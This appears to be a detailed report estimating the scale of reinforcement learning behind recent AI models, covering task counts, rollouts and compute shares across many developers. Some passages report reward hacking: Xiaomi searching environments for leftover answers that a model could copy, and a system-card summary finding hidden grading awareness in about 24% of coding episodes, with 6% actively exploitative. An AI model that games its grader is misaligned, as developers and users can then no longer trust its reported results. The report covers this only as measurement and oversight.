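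These checks can't detect tests that are too strict, because the original solution still passes them. A test taken from a pull request may require a particular error message or function name, so a different but equally good solution fails. To find such tests, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent judges which of the four solutions are correct, and Xiaomi reviews the task if those judgments disagree with the test results. For tasks with a known solution, Xiaomi also requires the tests to give the same results in eight repeated runs.

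A developer may report fewer tasks than another because it checked them more carefully. Xiaomi put MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks through these audits, then had a separate agent search the environments for ways to cheat, such as copies of the answer left in temporary files. Xiaomi repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent could find no more.

### Built, released and used

Xiaomi released some of its training tasks along with MiMo-V2.6. The release contains about 3,000 software-engineering tasks, 2,000 web-development tasks, 1,000 tasks that involve reproducing a security flaw and 1,000 office tasks, for a total of about 7,000. There are also about 1,000 music-composition tasks. Xiaomi counted distinct task identifiers, not environments.

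*MiMo-V2.6* describes using the released tasks to train a 9-billion-parameter model, with a separate RL run for each domain. Xiaomi had first trained this model on text generated by MiMo. The flagship, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters and was trained on a broader collection of tasks. Its coding tasks came from GitHub, requests by Xiaomi employees, detailed specifications, functions in existing programs, public sets and licensed data vendors. The flagship used 1,568 tasks in each training step, so the 7,000 released tasks would have lasted about four and a half steps. Some of them may have been in its training data, but they can't have made up much of it unless Xiaomi reused them many times.

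Xiaomi reports that the task mix for the flagship's run was 68% coding, 13% aesthetic design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following a long context. Readers can't convert these percentages into a number of distinct tasks without knowing the size of the pool.

Xiaomi also varied the harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and manages its working memory. In one experiment, it trained the model with four harnesses. He and colleagues' way of counting could give up to 12,000 task-environment pairs for 3,000 coding tasks in four harnesses, while counting task identifiers would give 3,000.

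Some models are known to have been trained on the public tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used tasks from two public sets, SWE-Gym and a subset of R2E-Gym, to train the model to fix software issues. Each step used 16 tasks with 64 rollouts per task. Xiaomi also used filtered public tasks to train its flagship MiMo-V2.6 model, and the sources it cites include Prime Intellect, SWE-rebench-V2, SWE-Lego, Multi-SWE and Scale-SWE. Since several developers draw on the same public sets, adding up their counts would count some tasks more than once.

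Outside suppliers also build tasks for a single customer's model. Prime Intellect reports on its home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, that it worked with NVIDIA to build 2,500 enterprise tasks for training Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That is far fewer than 365,000, but the tasks are long office workflows that the two companies verified.

The gap between tasks built and tasks used is hardest to judge for SWE-Universe. The Qwen team had 807,693 tasks available and used the collection in three ways. First, it had an existing model, Qwen3-Coder, attempt the tasks, kept 500,000 successful attempts (about 30 billion tokens of text), and trained another model to imitate them. In a separate experiment, it used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter model, after removing tasks that were too easy or too hard for that model. Finally, it applied the method to its flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3%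 on SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues do not report how many tasks the flagship attempted, so it may have trained on only a small part of the collection.

An environment can contribute to a model without being used in its RL. The Qwen team used environments to train by imitation, and Z.ai used its environments to produce worked examples for GLM-5 before RL began.

| Model or collection | Date | Count | What it counts | Reported use |
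|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 85,267 | Agentic tasks | RL training |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 1,827 | Simulated environments, holding 4,417 of those tasks | RL training |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | About 120,000 | Coding tasks | RL on more than 100,000 |
| SWE-Universe | February 2026 | 807,693 | Coding tasks from 52,960 repositories | Imitation and RL; number used for the flagship not given |
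| GLM-5 | February 2026 | More than 10,000 | Software environments, possibly including command-line tasks | Built for RL |
| Prime Intellect's collection | July 2026 | About 365,000 | Public tasks in 23 sets, including benchmarks | Available to anyone |
| MiMo-V2.6's public release | October 2026 | About 7,000 | Tasks, excluding music | RL on a 9-billion-parameter model |

Some recent models have no single final RL run whose environments could be counted. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, using RL in a different domain for each. It then distilled them into one final model, much as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that this distillation replaced the combined RL stage used for V3.2. DeepSeek's account of the specialists' training doesn't say how many environments or tasks it used. A full count could include everything that any specialist practised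 on, or only the tasks that the final model attempted itself. GLM-5's training also ended with distillation, using prompts from tasks that Z.ai had already used in RL, so adding up the tasks from each stage would count some of them twice.

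## What have the developers of closed models said about the scale of their reinforcement learning?

OpenAI began the current wave of RL with o1, but it has mostly compared the amount of RL between its models instead of publishing totals. Its September 2024 launch post for o1 included a chart in which scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose steadily with the compute used for RL. The compute axis was logarithmic and had no units, so the chart did not show how much compute OpenAI had used.

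### OpenAI's tenfold rise from o1 to o3

The best-known figure from a closed laboratory dates from April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that in RL it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" (the text a model generates before it answers). That sentence doesn't give a starting point, but a chart in the launch presentation showed o3 at about ten times o1's RL compute. OpenAI didn't disclose how much RL compute o1 used.

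OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times the compute of o1 is not enough to work out how many rollouts either model had. If o1 had as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, about 5.3 million, and each rollout took the same compute to generate and learn from for both OpenAI models, o3 would have had 53 million. If o1 had only a tenth as many as R1-Zero, o3 would have had 5.3 million.

A rise in compute doesn't have to come from more rollouts, either. Roughly,

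**RL compute = rollouts × average tokens per rollout × compute per token**

Longer answers raise the second term, and a larger model raises the third. All three rows below give a tenfold rise.

| Rollouts | Average length | Compute per token | RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | Unchanged | 10 times |
| 2 times | 5 times | Unchanged | 10 times |
| Unchanged | 5 times | 2 times | 10 times |

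In the last row, the number of rollouts is unchanged. o3's rollouts were probably somewhat longer, since OpenAI reported more reasoning per answer in the same sentence as the tenfold figure. That figure is good evidence that OpenAI used much more compute for RL, but weak evidence about the number of rollouts.

OpenAI's recent documents describe RL without giving figures. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one paragraph about RL, which explains that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through RL to think before answering, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The paragraph doesn't give the number of tasks, steps or rollouts, or make a comparison with an earlier model. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

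According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. The amount of training also depends on how long the GPUs ran. The figure doesn't separate pretraining from RL, which may have used the same machines at different times.

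### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has been more open about pretraining. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist published measurements of how well the company's base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet gone through RL, predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the text that comes next. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, taken from its own code and held out of training.

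Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, counted 13 models in the series, starting with GPT-3.5, and fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka called the release "great and rare transparency". The chart in Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model.

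The perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) don't show how much RL OpenAI does, because they were measured on models before RL training. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and use it to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures help competitors see OpenAI's position more clearly.

The pretraining record doesn't give the number of tokens or the compute either, only the result of pretraining. The closest equivalent for RL would be a series of success rates on one fixed set of tasks, measured before and after RL for each model. Such a series would be harder to interpret than perplexity, because developers change their tasks and graders between models and a success rate stops being informative once a model solves nearly everything. It would still show whether RL was adding more to each generation,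 which the o1-to-o3 multiple can't show by itself.

### Statements by xAI, Google and Meta

xAI made a claim similar to OpenAI's when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Its launch post said that the company had used Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". The training run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". At the launch event, xAI showed a chart comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3, in which the bar for RL compute had grown until it matched the bar for pretraining. The bars had no units.

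"Pretraining scale" could mean that RL used about as much compute as pretraining, as the chart implies, or that it ran on a cluster of the size normally used for pretraining. The second would be a weaker claim, because a large cluster might run for only a short time. xAI also said that it had made training six times as compute-efficient. If some of that gain came from using less compute per rollout, the number of rollouts may have grown more than compute, which rose tenfold.

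OpenAI's and xAI's multiples can't be used to compare the scale of the two companies' reinforcement learning, because a tenfold rise over o1 and a tenfold rise over Grok 3 could produce very different totals.

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 stated that the company had increased the training compute allocated to RL, but did not say by how much. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed RL data among the materials used after pretraining, without giving amounts. It also mentioned RL techniques that can use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

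In its April 2026 launch post for Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, Meta plotted the model's success rates against RL compute, measured in training steps. One line showed the average success rate, and another showed how often the model solved a task at least once in 16 attempts. Step counts are more useful than an axis without units, but they don't give the number of rollouts, since a step can contain 500 or 10,000. The 16 attempts aren't necessarily the group size (the number of rollouts per task in a training step), since Meta could have chosen that number just for the chart.

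### Anthropic's statements and safety documents

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all companies were still spending little on RL and that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to bring very large gains. He added that companies were quickly increasing this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He was describing the industry and did not say how much Anthropic spent, though the press has since reported a budget for Anthropic's RL environments.

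Anthropic's launch post for its newest models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has sections on performance, safety and availability but none on training. According to the post, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so their shared training should be counted only once. Mowshowitz's review of the models' system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary". *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 as undisclosed when Anthropic released that model in June 2026.

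Safety documents sometimes include training details that launch posts leave out. Researchers study transcripts of a model's rollouts to find out whether it cheats or behaves differently when it expects a grade. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of the model's activations (the intermediate values a neural network calculates as it works) during RL transcripts. Anthropic evidently keeps and searches such transcripts, so it should be able to count them, but "large-scale" doesn't specify how many there are.

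Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reported that about 24% of training episodes (rollouts) in some coding environments showed hidden awareness of grading. Readers cannot calculate the number of episodes from this percentage alone, because it could represent 2,400 of 10,000 or 2.4 million of 10 million. The percentage also applies only to coding environments with a high risk that the model would exploit the grader, so even with an exact number of episodes that showed this awareness, readers could calculate only the total for those environments.

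The same summary adds that 6% were "actively exploitative", but does not make clear what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of all the episodes examined, a quarter of the aware episodes were exploitative. If it is a share of the aware episodes, only about 1.4% of all episodes were exploitative.

Readers can also mistake evaluation counts for training counts. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI used the simulation to compare how often Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were flagged for misaligned behaviour, so the count doesn't indicate how many tasks OpenAI used in RL.

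### Microsoft's settings for MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft has published far more than the five companies above. In June 2026 Microsoft AI released *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on the reasoning model of the same name, which has 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any one token. The report describes three long RL runs, which the company calls climbs. One trained a specialist in science, mathematics and competitive programming, another trained one in software engineering and tool use, and the third trained one in helpfulness and safety. Microsoft then fine-tuned a single model on text generated by the three specialists and finished it with a short RL run.

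Microsoft's report describes runs of "many thousands of steps" without an exact total, but it gives the batch size, so readers can estimate the number of rollouts per thousand steps. Each batch contains 7,040 sequences after packing, which joins short rollouts end to end to waste less computing power. Each sequence contains at least one rollout, and Microsoft caps the batch at 12,000 rollouts, so a full batch contains between 7,040 and 12,000 rollouts.

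| Training steps | Rollouts at 7,040 per step | Rollouts at 12,000 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5.6 million | 9.6 million |
| 1,000 | 7.0 million | 12.0 million |
| 2,000 | 14.1 million | 24.0 million |
| 5,000 | 35.2 million | 60.0 million |

The totals are derived, and the step counts in the first column are examples. At these batch sizes, a run would pass R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts after 444 to 756 steps. Microsoft calls the science and mathematics run the longest of the three and says that its methods sustained runs over "thousands of steps". If that means at least 2,000 steps for this run, it used at least 14 million rollouts, more than two and a half times R1-Zero's total. One chart in the report covers 800 steps of a single run, but one of that run's settings differs from the standard recipe, so its batch size may also differ.

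The main uncertainty is what Microsoft means by a step. Its software updates the weights five times before sending them to the machines that generate rollouts. The table assumes that each update has its own batch, which is the usual meaning of "batch size". If one batch covered all five updates and each update counted as a step, the totals would be a fifth as large.

As a rough check on these totals, Microsoft AI says elsewhere in the report that its RL runs typically produced far more than about a million successful rollouts. The recipe keeps only groups in which 10–80% of rollouts succeed, so 1,000 steps at 7,040 rollouts each would include between 0.7 million and 5.6 million successes. With a fifth as many rollouts per step, 1,000 steps would include at most 1.1 million. Over several thousand steps, the reported number of successes fits the larger totals comfortably, but it could also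 fit the smaller ones if the success rate was high enough.

### Rollouts that Microsoft generated and discarded

The table counts only the rollouts used to update the model, and Microsoft generated more than that. For each task, the model first generates 16 rollouts, and the software drops the task unless one to 12 of them succeed (the limits are 5% and 80%). If the task passes, the model completes a group of 128 rollouts. The software keeps the group only if 13 to 102 of the 128 succeed (the limits are 10% and 80%).

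A task that fails the early check uses 16 rollouts instead of 128. If half of all tasks failed the early check and the rest passed both checks, discarded rollouts would add only 12.5% to the number used. The check also rejects some suitable tasks by chance. When the model's true success rate on a task is 10%, all 16 early attempts fail about 19% of the time.

Microsoft's account of this procedure is slightly inconsistent. In one passage the group of 128 includes the 16 early rollouts, but in another the software requests 128 more, which would mean 144 rollouts for every task that passes the early check. The software also discards rollouts from a version of the model more than eight refreshes old. This matters most for long rollouts, which take more time to finish and tend to belong to the hardest tasks.

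In Microsoft's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips (84%) generated rollouts, and the other 768 updated the model's weights.

### Restarts and changes of base model

Microsoft's long runs included restarts. Early in development, small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that updated the weights sometimes built up until training collapsed. Going back to a saved copy of the model often didn't help, because the damage could begin many steps before it became visible. Microsoft instead collected successful rollouts from the failed run, fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on them, and resumed RL from there. It used the same method to carry progress to newer base models.

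The final science and mathematics specialist therefore learned indirectly from earlier models' rollouts, as DeepSeek-R1 learned from R1-Zero's. Counting only the last unbroken stretch of training would leave out most of the specialist's training history. An even narrower count, limited to the weights Microsoft released as MAI-Thinking-1, would include only the short final run, for which the report gives no number of steps. The estimate of at least 14 million covers the whole science and mathematics climb, including restarts.

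### The size of Microsoft's task collections

Microsoft's science and mathematics collection has more than 5 million questions, including over 550,000 in its hardest portion. Another 160,000 problems come from competitive programming. For software engineering, Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests from public GitHub repositories and filtered them in stages.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
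| Public pull requests | 102 million |
| Merged, fairly small, with tests and a linked issue | About 4.87 million |
| An agent built a working image | 2.08 million |
| At least one test changed from failing to passing after the fix | 745,452 |
| Passed repeated checks in the training system | 265,617 |

These 265,617 environments come from 94,044 repositories, fewer than three per repository on average. The Qwen team's SWE-Universe has three times as many tasks, from little more than half as many repositories. About three-quarters of its filtered pull requests became tasks, compared with 5.5% of Microsoft's. This may be partly because the Qwen team's agent could write new tests, whereas Microsoft relied on the tests in the original pull requests and checked them again on the machines it used for RL.

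The number of environments that Microsoft used in RL may differ from 265,617. A further stage scored the quality of each environment, and an agent rewrote poor task descriptions. Microsoft also created new tasks from working images that had failed its quality checks. At the reported pace of about 20 finished environments a minute, building 265,617 would take about nine days. The main limit on that pace was the capacity of the language models that built the environments. They processed 12 million tokens a minute, or about 600,000 for each finished environment.

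Microsoft generated more than 150 simulated environments for general tool use, many with more than 50 tools. They contain 130,000 tasks, or about 870 per environment. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 12 times as many simulated environments but only 4,417 tasks.

At these batch sizes, one run can use only a small part of a large collection. With groups of 128, a batch of 7,040 to 12,000 rollouts covers about 55 to 94 tasks. At 94 tasks per step, a run would need more than 50,000 steps to learn from each of the 5 million science and mathematics questions once. Using each software-engineering environment once would take 2,800 to 4,800 steps, and that run also included tool-use and science tasks. Microsoft's model can't have learned from most of the 5 million questions through RL unless the runs were much longer than "many thousands of steps" suggests, though it may have attempted others that were then discarded.

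### SWE-2 and Composer

Two companies that make programming tools have said by what multiple they increased the scale of their RL training. In September 2026 Cognition released SWE-2, a coding model for its Devin products. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) says the company tripled the number of its RL environments, but the summary of changes doesn't give the starting number, so the total can't be calculated from the summary.

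Cognition also says that it "scaled RL to the multi-trillion-parameter regime for the first time". That describes the size of the model being trained. SWE-2 starts from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as the base of Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7. Each rollout takes more compute with a larger model, so Cognition could have used more compute for RL than before while generating fewer rollouts.

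Kimi K3 had already been through extensive RL, including training in many of the 51.2 million sandboxes that Moonshot counted. Cognition's further RL raised the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a coding benchmark, from 44.2% to 50.0%. The published figures don't show which company did more RL. If Moonshot did more, a count of Cognition's rollouts alone would leave out most of the RL behind SWE-2.

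The two developers also organised the work differently. Moonshot trained nine models for its combinations of domain and reasoning effort, but Cognition trained all effort levels in one run. Its reward was

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where S is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failure, C is the rollout's cost, and λₑ is the penalty on cost at effort level e. A higher penalty teaches the model to work more cheaply at that level. One Cognition run therefore does a job that Moonshot divided among several models, so the number of runs behind a product is a poor guide to the number of rollouts.

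According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it used 20 times as much RL for Composer 1.5 as for its previous model, on the same pretrained base. Cursor also said this RL took more compute than pretraining the base had. The amount of RL used for the earlier model is unpublished, but the two statements together imply that it took more than one-twentieth, or 5%, of the base's pretraining compute.

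Converting that ratio into a number of rollouts would require knowing the pretraining compute, the model's size and the average length of an attempt. The same article cites Cursor's disclosure to argue that RL now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories. One company's coding model is weak evidence for that, because a developer that builds on an existing base model can use a lot of compute on RL without doing a large pretraining run of its own.

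## What share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning?

Compute is the measure of RL that outsiders can most often compare across models. A rollout may take seconds or hours, and developers count environments in incompatible ways, but an hour on a given chip is the same resource in RL as in pretraining. The RL compute share is RL compute divided by a stated base, usually pretraining compute, though some developers use all training compute or all research compute.

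RL compute can be given as a percentage of pretraining compute or of total training compute, and the gap between the two figures widens as RL grows. If RL takes r times as much compute as pretraining and there are no other stages, its share of the total is r / (1 + r). RL compute equal to 5% of pretraining is therefore 4.8% of the total, while RL compute equal to 100% of pretraining is 50% of the total.

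Developers also measure compute in different units, some in chip-hours, some in money, and some in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications). RL tends to perform fewer FLOP per chip-hour than pretraining, so its share of the same training run can be small in FLOP but much larger in chip-hours.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3.2

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining the base model on the same type of chip.

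**101,376 / 2,664,000 = 3.8%**

Rounding the RL figure to 100,000 GPU-hours gives 3.75%. DeepSeek also used 119,000 GPU-hours to extend V3's context length (the amount of text it can handle at once). Including that stage and the RL itself in the total lowers the share to 3.5%. R1-Zero's RL run averaged about 69 GPU-seconds for each of its 5.3 million rollouts, including the weight updates.

The 3.8% covers only R1-Zero's final run, not DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used A100 GPUs. Training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same 512 GPUs, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours. Adding both to R1-Zero's hours gives about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining total, but some of that went to fine-tuning instead of RL.

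The introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports "a post-training computational budget exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost", without giving a figure in GPU hours. That budget covers fine-tuning as well as RL, and DeepSeek doesn't give the split. RL probably took most of it, since DeepSeek trained specialist models in six domains with large-scale RL, used them to produce training data for a single model, and then trained that model with thousands of further RL steps.

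It is also unclear whether "pre-training cost" includes the 946 billion tokens of continued pretraining that DeepSeek ran on an existing model before post-training. If it means only V3's original 2,664,000 GPU-hours, V3.2's post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours, at least 2.6 times as many as R1-Zero's RL.

### MiniMax M4

The Chinese developer MiniMax released M4 in December 2026 and reported spending "the equivalent of 20% of pre-training compute" on its RL. That 20% is about five times R1-Zero's share, and it equals 16.7% of RL and pre-training compute combined. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active per token. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes RL on clusters of 10,000 accelerators.

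MiniMax spread the 20% across many models. It trained specialists in 28 domains and then merged them, though 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an article on the M4 technical report, describes the 28 as separate task tracks in seven or more domains. If the 20% covers all 28 specialists, each used on average 0.7% of M4's pretraining compute, a smaller proportion than R1-Zero's single run.

MiniMax merged the specialists by distillation, much as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. To save compute, it first trained the combined model on only the beginning of each attempt, then extended that portion in stages. In its experiments, models trained this way matched or slightly beat the specialists and used about 40% of the GPU-hours that full-length attempts would have taken. It is unclear from MiniMax's launch post whether the 20% includes this stage.

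According to 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, MiniMax found no sign that the benefits of RL were running out at this scale and plans to raise RL's compute ratio to 50%. If that ratio is still measured against pretraining compute, RL would grow from 20% to 50% of pretraining, a factor of 2.5. If it is measured against RL and pretraining combined, RL would equal pretraining, a fivefold increase.

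MiniMax's launch post also reports that RL and evaluation account for 30–40% of the company's total research and development compute. That total covers all its research work, including trials, failed runs and models it never releases, and the 30–40% share includes evaluation, which is not training. The 20% figure instead compares two parts of making one model.

Both figures can be true at once. Suppose M4's pretraining took 100 units of compute and its RL took 20, and MiniMax used 200 units on other research, including 80 for RL experiments and evaluation. RL and evaluation would then account for 100 of 320 units, or 31%. These amounts are invented, and many others would fit, so readers can't derive either percentage from the other.

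*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, helps explain why experiments and evaluation use so much compute. The theory of RL is less developed than that of pretraining, so the institute had to run each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Evaluating the intermediate models also took a larger share of compute than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

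### The full accounts for Olmo 3

The fullest public accounting of RL compute covers the Olmo 3 family, which has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the GPU-hours for every stage of training, including experiments and failed runs. RL took 1.41 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 17%.

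The total leaves out 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with a different type of chip. The institute used that machine to generate synthetic data, which included filtering out tasks that were too easy for RL.

Only about 115,000 of the 1.41 million GPU-hours used for RL went into the final runs. The institute used about 11 GPU-hours on RL development for every one in the final RL runs, compared with about two for pretraining, because the final pretraining runs were so large. Counting development therefore more than doubles RL's share of the total. The table shows five shares calculated from the same accounts.

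| RL hours counted | Base | RL share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | All GPU-hours, with development | 1.4% |
| Final runs | All final runs | 7.8% |
| Final runs | Final pretraining runs | 9.0% |
| All RL, with development | All GPU-hours, with development | 17% |
| All RL, with development | All pretraining, with development | 35% |

All five figures are correct. R1-Zero's 3.8% is comparable with the 9.0%, and M4's 20% probably is too. MiniMax's 30–40% is closer to the 17% in what it counts, but it also includes evaluation.

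The share also varies within the family. The final RL run used 9.1% as much compute as pretraining for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, but 0.5% for the Instruct model of the same size. For the two smaller models, the shares were 4.2% and 1.6%. The large Think model learned from about 33 times as many tokens in RL as the large Instruct model because its answers were longer and it trained for more steps.

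Morrison and colleagues measured energy as well as time. They recorded each GPU's power draw more than once a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and other building overheads. Generating rollouts used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to the large Think model.

That 87% depends partly on an assumed power draw. The energy given for generation equals its GPU-hours multiplied by a flat 600 watts and the two overhead factors, so it appears to be an estimate rather than a measurement. The conclusion would hold even at 400 watts, with generation accounting for 82%.

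Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading models, and a research institute may experiment more per finished model than a company does. To address these differences, Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs made up 10–23% of research compute spending at three large AI companies, compared with 18% for Olmo 3. The estimate supports the point that final runs are a small part of the total, but it doesn't separate RL from other work.

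Most developers count only the final runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is unusually clear that its table of GPU-hours excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The table gives 763 GPU-hours for RL, about 1.4% of the hours listed. It includes continued pretraining but not the original pretraining of the model that the developers started from, which would make the RL share even smaller.

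The next table sets the main shares beside what each one counts.

| Model | Numerator | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Final RL run | Pretraining GPU-hours | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Pretraining cost | More than 10% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | Final RL run | Pretraining GPU-hours | 9.1% |
| Olmo 3, whole family | RL with development | All GPU-hours | 17% |
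| MiniMax M4 | RL | Pretraining compute | 20% |
| MiniMax, all research | RL and evaluation | Research and development compute | 30–40% |

### Converting rollouts into compute

When a developer publishes rollouts but no compute, a simple rule gives an estimate in FLOP. To generate one token, a model performs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from that token takes about six: two to process it again and four to work out how each weight should change. If N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens in all the rollouts, then

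**RL compute ≈ 2NT (generation) + 6NT (updates) = 8NT**

Pretraining involves no generation, so it takes about 6ND, where D is the number of pretraining tokens. Dividing one by the other cancels N:

**RL share of pretraining FLOP ≈ 8T / 6D = 1.33 × T / D**

Xiaomi's flagship MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a useful example because *MiMo-V2.6* reports every number required to apply the rule to one training step. The model has 42 billion active parameters. Each step uses 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, for a total of 25,088 rollouts containing 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. At the midpoint of 3.2 billion, the average rollout has about 128,000 tokens.

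- **Generation:** 2 × 42 billion × 3.2 billion = 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- **Updates:** 6 × 42 billion × 3.2 billion = 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- **Total for one step:** about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Xiaomi pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion = 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One RL step therefore takes about one seven-thousandth as much compute as pretraining. If Xiaomi hypothetically used 20% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, it would need about 1,400 steps and 35 million rollouts. The same compute would be enough for about 900 million rollouts of 5,000 tokens, a plausible length for R1-Zero's answers.

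The factor of eight applies only if the model trains on every rollout it generates. A discarded rollout takes only the 2N operations per token for generation. If the developer discards one rollout for each one it keeps, the compute per token used for training rises from 8N to 10N, an increase of a quarter, even though the number of rollouts doubles. Some training methods also compare the model with a fixed earlier copy of itself, which adds roughly another 2N per token.

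Grading can add more compute. A unit test uses little, but Xiaomi also has AI agents compare the 16 solutions to a task and judge their quality. Grading made up 12.7% of the $2.6 million cost of RL for the flagship model.

### What long contexts add

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Leaving it out matters little for short answers, but it can matter more for agentic rollouts, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

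MiMo-V2.6-Pro limits attention compute by restricting attention to the latest 128 tokens in 60 of its 70 layers. In the other ten, attention covers the whole context. Based on their published dimensions, these ten layers together use about 820,000 FLOP to relate one new token to one earlier token. In a rollout that grows to 128,000 tokens, an average token has 64,000 before it, so attention adds about 52 billion FLOP to the 84 billion that the rule gives for generating a token, an increase of about 60%. At the model's limit of 1 million tokens, attention would take roughly ten times as much compute as the rest of the calculation for each new token.

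DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for attention differently in V3.2. A small component scans the earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them, and the main attention calculation covers only those. The scan still takes longer as the context grows, but it uses far less compute than full attention would.

Long rollouts also require repeated computation. Like Moonshot, Xiaomi pauses unfinished rollouts at each update, and the updated model must reprocess each rollout's history before continuing it. Reprocessing a 100,000-token history takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the basic rule's estimate for generating and learning from a whole 128,000-token rollout. A rollout that spans several updates needs this reprocessing several times.

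### What idle hardware adds

The rule can be checked against GPU time using the figures for Olmo 3. The large Think model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, then learned from about 18.7 billion in RL. Under the rule, RL used 1.33 × 18.7 billion / 6 trillion = 0.4% as much FLOP as pretraining. But it took 9.1% as many GPU-hours, a percentage about 22 times as high. Dividing the estimated FLOP by the GPU time for each kind of work shows where the difference comes from.

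| Work | Estimated FLOP | GPU-hours | FLOP per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 1,050,287 | 305 trillion |
| RL, updating weights | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 27,400 | 36 trillion |
| RL, generating rollouts | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 68,500 | 5 trillion |

Most of the shortfall in the second row comes from GPUs waiting for rollouts. The GPUs that updated the weights were idle about 75% of the time because each batch of rollouts took around eight times as long to generate as to train on. A few very long answers could delay the rest of the batch.

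The GPUs that generated rollouts were busy but inefficient. In pretraining, a model processes all the tokens of a text at once, but it generates rollouts one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Generating many rollouts together lets them share each fetch, but each rollout needs memory for its own stored history, so long contexts limit how many fit on a chip. The rate of 5 trillion may also be somewhat too low, because the 18.7 billion tokens may exclude rollouts that the institute discarded. Even if it had discarded half of its rollouts, the rate would only rise to about 10 trillion.

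The gap is similar for R1-Zero. Its RL took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but, assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per answer, would have used only 0.24% as much FLOP.

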